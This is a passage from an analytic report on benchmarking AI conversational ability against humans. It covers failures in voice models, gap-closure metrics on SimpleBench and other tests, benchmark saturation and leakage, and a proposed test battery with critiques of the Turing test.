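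Gibberish begins long after the first step is gone, perhaps because later steps, which the model computed while the first was still available, preserve some of its influence for a while.

The models also repeat themselves because they copy their own earlier speech. After Kim and colleagues made PersonaPlex say "purple" 32 times, the word made up 28% of what it said over the next 20 seconds. For Moshi, the figure was under 10%.

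The fix needs no retraining. The software always keeps the first step, and it makes recently used words less likely without making the model less likely to speak. In the replays, gibberish disappeared from both models. Repetition fell from 26 runs to none for Moshi and from 36 to one for PersonaPlex. Prolonged silences fell from 40 to three for Moshi but only from 34 to 19 for PersonaPlex, which usually started talking again within a minute.

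Early in a conversation, listeners found Moshi's replies less intelligible and less suited to the context with the repetition penalty than without it, presumably because people naturally reuse words. The penalty also doesn't extend the model's memory. If a user mentions her broken leg at the start of a call, the model's replies may not take it into account ten minutes later.

Kim and colleagues established the cause only for Moshi and PersonaPlex. The other three models never discard anything, so their failures must have a different cause.

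### Newer voice models and the pace of change

GPT-Live wasn't among the five models. Uberti and Malkani write that when the context gets too long during a call, OpenAI's system prepares a second copy of the model with a condensed version of the conversation while the first copy keeps talking, then switches to the second. This might also prevent the kind of collapse that affected Moshi, since the new copy rebuilds its memory from the beginning.

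OpenAI says that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Most of those conversations would have ended before a model like Moshi began to fail, so the result is weak evidence about longer calls. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to paying ChatGPT users in October 2026 and to outside developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

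The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than the company's GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. The language-learning company Speak also found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. These large improvements come from a one-time design change, so they don't show how much voice models improve in a typical year.

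Other results on Full-Duplex-Bench don't form a trend either. *D2* used only the first 200 samples from each part, while HiThink Turn's score combines two versions of the benchmark. The results of the speech-to-speech Turing test come from a single period, which ended ten months before GPT-Live came out. There are therefore no two comparable dates from which to calculate a pace. Adding recordings of newer systems to the test's online platform could supply a second date, but the recordings would have to keep their pauses and interruptions to show whether full-duplex models have learned to take turns like people.

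## How to tell whether the gap is closing

One way to compare progress on different tests is gap closure, the share of the distance from chance to the human baseline that a model has covered:

gap closure = (model score − chance) / (human score − chance)

A model that guesses scores 0%, and one that matches people scores 100%.

### Gap closure on SimpleBench

On SimpleBench, chance is 16.7% and the nine-person human baseline is 83.7%, a gap of 67.0 points. o1-preview scored 41.7%, 25.0 points above chance, so it had closed 25.0 / 67.0 = 37% of the gap. The table repeats the calculation for other leading models. The last column divides the model's score by the human score without subtracting chance, a simpler method used in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

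| Model | Date | Score | Gap closure | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% | 16% | 33% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% | 37% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% | 104% | 103% |

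The simpler method overstates how well weak models do. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, which was 21% of the human score, but this was hardly better than guessing and closed only 2% of the gap.

When a model scores close to humans, the estimated share of the gap it has closed depends heavily on the human baseline. With so few participants, the true human score could be from about 79% to 89%. Across that range, o1-preview would have closed 35% to 40% of the gap, and Fable 5.1 would have closed 97% to 112%. Against the 92% that Philip reported for a more motivated group, Fable 5.1 has closed 93% of the gap. Models have clearly closed most of the gap since 2024, but whether any gap remains depends on which people we compare them with.

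The formula doesn't work for the three-party Turing test that Jones and Bergen used in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Chance and the human level are both 50%, so the formula would divide by zero.

In a two-party test, a weak machine's score can serve as the baseline instead of chance. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time, GPT-4 54% and real people 67%. GPT-4 had therefore covered 32 of the 45 percentage points between ELIZA and people, or 71%. A different weak machine would give a different percentage, so this measure is useful only for comparing models within one experiment.

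### Why sharded requests are hard to compare

The average performance loss on requests split across several messages fell by about a seventh in nine months, from 39% in the original study by Laban and colleagues to 33% in February 2026, according to The Decoder. On SimpleBench, the gap between the best model and people shrank by about two thirds in five months, from 21.3 points in June 2025 to 7.3 in November. Models seem to be improving much faster at common sense than at piecing together requests, but the two rates measure different things.

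The sharding loss measures how much worse a model does when a request arrives in pieces than when it arrives whole. People might also do worse, so how much of the gap between models and people has closed depends on how much people lose. The models' loss has fallen from 39% to 33%. If people lose nothing, the gap has shrunk by 15%. If people lose 20%, it has shrunk from 19 points to 13, or by 32%. If people lose 30%, it has shrunk from nine points to three, or by 67%.

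A loss is also a ratio, so it can change little even when scores improve a lot. Suppose one model scores 60% on full requests and loses 39% of that score when the requests arrive in pieces, while its successor scores 90% and loses 33%. The score on requests that arrive in pieces has risen from 37% to 60%, but the loss has fallen by only six percentage points.

SimpleBench's figures follow the best model at each date, while the sharding figures average over a group of models that changed between the two tests. The second group may have included more or fewer weak models.

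### When the test changes along with the model

A fair measure of progress compares models under the same conditions, including the same scoring rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an example of how much the scoring rule can matter. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5 with a setting that let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer any question Fable 5 refused. With this setting, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score was 55.56%. The same change lowered Fable 5's average across all the company's tests by only 0.22 points, so someone looking only at the average would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

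Test results can depend heavily on the prompt. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. Stanford HAI warns that non-standard prompts make models hard to compare, and reports that independent testers sometimes get lower scores than developers publish.

### Leaked and hand-picked questions

Test questions leak into training data over time, so leaks inflate later scores more than earlier ones. A model that can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them will score 68% if it has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. If the test had SimpleBench's chance and human scores, the model's gap closure would rise from 65% to 77% without any gain in ability.

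Keeping the questions private should help, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that it had little effect on whether a test became saturated. Only four of the 60 tests in the study were private, so it could have missed a large benefit.

Many test-makers keep only questions that models have failed. This makes the first scores artificially low, because some of those failures were bad luck. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 draft questions correctly, it will get about 500 wrong. If the test-maker keeps only those, the model's first score is 0%. The model will score about 50% if it takes the test again, and so will a new model that is no better. Questions that the model fails every time don't cause this problem.

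Leading models gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, which Stanford HAI describes as built to be hard for AI. Part of that gain could be a rebound of this kind. Testers can measure the rebound by rerunning the old model on the finished test.

Faulty questions also distort scores, since nobody can reliably get them right. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of questions are invalid in GSM8K, the school maths test from which Laban and colleagues took their maths problems, but the rate for the whole test may be far lower. Stanford HAI's chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty.

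### Weak human baselines

Many tests have no human baseline, and those that do often give few details about how the people took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 tests of models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine reported a human baseline, 47 of them gave a score, and only one stated a time limit. Without a stated time limit, readers can't tell whether a model is being compared with people who had ten seconds per question or ten minutes, which are very different standards.

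Even the meaning of the human score can be unclear. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, lists people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the test's technical paper implies about 53%. A model that solved 53% of the puzzles would have closed about half of the gap if the human score is 100%, and all of it if the human score is 53%.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. This is a good rule for most of the tests here, but not for memory, because a friend normally remembers conversations without a searchable transcript of them all.

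### Model judges and simulated users

Suppose a model judge rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. A model whose true score is s will then get:

measured score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If m and f are both 5%, a true score of 20% is measured as 23% and a true score of 90% as 86%, so a real gain of 70 points appears as 63. These errors cancel out when calculating gap closure if the same judge marks the models, the people and the random guesses, because every difference between scores shrinks by the same factor. They don't cancel out if the judge favours the way models write, or if researchers switch judges between dates.

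Simulated users are harder to correct for. Laban and colleagues say that revealing one detail per message "can seem unrealistic and adversarial", and they describe their simulator as a way to study models, not users. The simulator behaves in much the same way each time, so it probably distorts the size of the loss more than the change in the loss over time. That would no longer be true if developers trained models on simulated conversations, as *Found in Conversation* did, because the models might learn to handle the simulator better than they handle people.

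### How quickly tests wear out

Stanford HAI finds that AI models now reach near-top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can use a computer, accuracy rose in 2025 from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2.

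Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but higher scores may still be achievable. Stagnation could describe MultiChallenge, where three models scored between 63% and 66%. The researchers measure saturation by comparing the best score with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−(difference / standard error of the difference)²)

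An index near 1 means the difference is small enough to be noise. By this formula, SimpleBench's index rose from 0.39 in November 2025 to 0.89 in September 2026, or from "moderate" to "high" saturation. SimpleBench will soon be unable to show whether new models are better than Fable 5.1.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 tests, but that figure depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate. This makes scores look noisier and tests look more saturated. With SimpleBench's real 213 questions, its September index would be 0.17, which counts as "low". When the researchers used the real numbers for all 60 tests, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the tests changed little.

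New tests may wear out almost as often as old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that 54.5% of tests more than five years old had worn out, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A ceiling can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. On SimpleBench, gap closure rose by 31 points in the nine months to June 2025, but by only 15 in the ten months to September 2026. Progress didn't slow when measured by the error rate, which fell by 36% in the first period (from 58.3% to 37.6%) and by 43% in the second (from 23.6% to 13.4%).

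### The scores so far

The next table gives the earliest and latest scores from the same test under similar conditions. Dates refer to the model's release or the test, and a dash marks a score that is missing or not comparable.

| Component | Test | Earliest | Latest | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | Jones and Bergen, win rate with plain prompt | 21% (May 2024) | 36% (February 2025) | 50% |
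| Long expert questioning | – | – | – | – |
| Commonsense, facts stated | SimpleBench | 27.5% (June 2024) | 86.6% (September 2026) | 83.7% |
| Hidden constraints, two options | CORE-100, selectivity | – | 0.876 (July 2026) | 0.867 |
| Hidden constraints, no options | SaliTrap, traps avoided | 44.5% (February 2026) | 54.8% (April 2026) | – |
| Requests over many messages | Laban and colleagues, loss | 39% (May 2025) | 33% (February 2026) | – |
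| Consistency | MultiChallenge | 63.2% (August 2025) | 65.7% (November 2025) | – |
| Memory | BEAM, 100,000 tokens | – | 56.2% (2026) | – |
| Social inference | DialToM, choosing the continuation | 20–38% (June 2025) | 80–87% (November 2025) | 80–100% (two experts) |
| Speech | *Human or Machine?*, Chinese | – | 23% (2025) | 70% |

The short-chat row uses the plain-prompt scores, which understate what models can do when given a persona. BEAM has no earlier score in the table because researchers corrected its judge between the two measurements.

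Only three rows have both a human score and two dated scores. Most of the "latest" scores are old, and only SimpleBench's comes from the newest models.

### A proposed set of tests

To settle whether the gap is closing, a set of tests would need human scores for every component and new questions before the old ones stop being useful. The table lists a proposed set. Where it gives a margin, the result should rule out anything worse than that margin with 95% confidence.

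| Component | Test | Human comparison | Length | Repeat | Gap closed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | Three-party test, plain and persona prompts | Human witnesses | 5 and 15 minutes | Yearly | Win rate above 40% |
| Long expert questioning | Three-party test with trained judges | Human witnesses | 5, 15, 60 and 120 minutes | Yearly | Win rate above 40% at every length |
| Commonsense | 500 new questions like SimpleBench's, half without options | 100 adults | One message | Six months | Within 5 points of people |
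| Hidden constraints | Paired questions, and impossible requests mixed with possible ones | 100 adults | 1 and 10 messages | Six months | Selectivity within 0.05 of people's |
| Requests over many messages | Sharded requests, from simulated and real users | 100 adults who receive the same messages | 2, 4 and 8 messages | Six months | Score within 5 points of people's, and loss no more than 5 points greater |
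| Consistency | A fact, rule or character set early and tested later | 100 adults in the same chats | 10, 50 and 200 messages | Six months | Within 5 points at every length |
| Memory | Replies that need an earlier conversation, mixed with replies that don't | Pairs of people who can't reread their messages | 1 week, 1 month and 3 months | Yearly | Within 5 points on both kinds |
| Social inference | True and false beliefs, hints and literal remarks | 100 adults | One story, and 10 messages | Six months | Within 5 points on each kind |
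| Speech | Live three-party telephone calls | Human speakers | 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes | Yearly | Win rate above 40% at every length |

Some of the tools already exist. Microsoft has released the code for sharded conversations, and UC San Diego notes that a version of Jones and Bergen's interface is online. The memory test would be the hardest to build, since pairs of people would have to talk for three months. The speech test also needs the human and the machine to use the same telephone line, so that sound quality doesn't reveal which is which.

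**The long test should use the same judges throughout.** Each judge would question one person and one machine for two hours and give a provisional verdict after 5, 15 and 60 minutes, with no feedback until the end. Suppose accuracy rises from 54% at five minutes to 68% at two hours, as it would if each message provided a fresh clue, and 30% of judges change their verdict. About 120 sessions would then give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Using separate groups would take about 190 sessions for each length, because some judges are better than others.

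Giving an early verdict might make judges reluctant to change their minds. A second group of judges could give only a final verdict to check for this. Judges should also have practice in exposing chatbots, which Kurzweil and Kapor's wager doesn't require. Some sessions should use a deliberately weak machine to identify careless judges, as Jones and Bergen's games did.

Another version could use judges who know the human witness. Wellyanto and colleagues penalised unrelated personal questions in their games between friends, but this version would rely on such questions. The machine would have access to the witness's old messages, and a friend imitating the witness would provide the human comparison.

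Jones and Bergen passed any machine whose win rate was not significantly below 50%, which makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. In 30 games, a machine with only 11 wins would pass. The 40% threshold instead requires evidence that the true win rate is above 40%, which favors larger experiments. A perfect imitator would need about 155 games to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. With one judge and one human witness in each two-hour session, those games would take 620 hours of people's time for each model.

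The five-point margin is a matter of judgement, and a stricter tester could choose three points. In a test with 500 questions and 100 people who answer 25 each, a model that really performs as well as people would meet the five-point standard nearly nine times in ten. If we treat the nine SimpleBench participants' answers as independent, Fable 5.1 would already meet that standard on the existing figures, but Fable 5 would not.

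Each round should also retest an old model on the new questions. A change in its score would show whether they are harder or easier than the previous ones. Researchers should choose a model that anyone can download, because a company can withdraw its models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A gap should count as closed only if a model meets the standard in two rounds in a row, since a single good result could be luck.

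The scores for each ability should stay separate. If a model scores 110% on commonsense and 50% on memory, an average of 80% hides that it will forget what a friend told it last month.

### Whether imitation is the right target

Some researchers think that none of this measures the right thing. "The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five others, argues that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of advanced AI, even though most researchers abandoned his test as a formal benchmark years ago. As CHIA summarises it, the article proposes three other ways to judge an AI system:

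- Diversity asks whether the system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of placing it on a single ladder towards human level.
- Partnership asks whether working with the system makes people more capable over time, or leads them to rely on it and lose skills.
- Systemicity asks whether using the system benefits society as a whole, including people who never use it themselves.

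King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports that participants at a Cambridge conference considered the Turing test "not dead" but a "limiting metaphor", and wanted tests of how systems learn, reason and affect people. A speaker quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations.

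*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that Turing was offering a thought experiment about what computers could do, and that practical tests became common only in the 1990s. This is a better defense of Turing than of the tests, since the critics mainly object to how people use the tests now.

The critics are right about many practical uses. A medical assistant should remember a patient's allergy perfectly, even though a person might forget it, and nobody benefits if it makes typing errors. But asking for a missing detail, noticing an impossible plan and understanding a hint are useful whether or not anyone mistakes the system for a person. Most of the proposed tests measure abilities like these, so a supporter of the *Science* article could use them with a different target for each role. The tests don't measure long-term effects on users and society, which would need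 separate studies.

Imitation is still worth measuring separately, because anyone worried about bots that pose as people needs to know how well they do it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ability to imitate people was largely unrelated to its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so those scores can't be used to measure it.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps Turing's judge but replaces the conversation with work tasks. A machine or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and video-call software, and the judge designs tasks that take several days. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

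Ng thinks a demanding public test would expose how much companies are exaggerating their closeness to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He also points out that developers can tune their models to a fixed set of questions but can't prepare for tasks that a judge hasn't revealed. He says the Loebner Prize showed that faking typing errors could matter more than intelligence in the original Turing test.

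His test would use several components at once, because a call-centre operator has to follow a request as the caller explains it, apply recent training and notice when someone is annoyed. If a machine did badly, the result wouldn't show which component had failed. A machine could also pass while sounding nothing like a person, as long as the callers got what they needed.

Passing a test on one job would also be weak evidence of general ability. A machine that matches skilled people at 95% of jobs has a 95% chance of passing if the judge picks one job at random, but only a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row.
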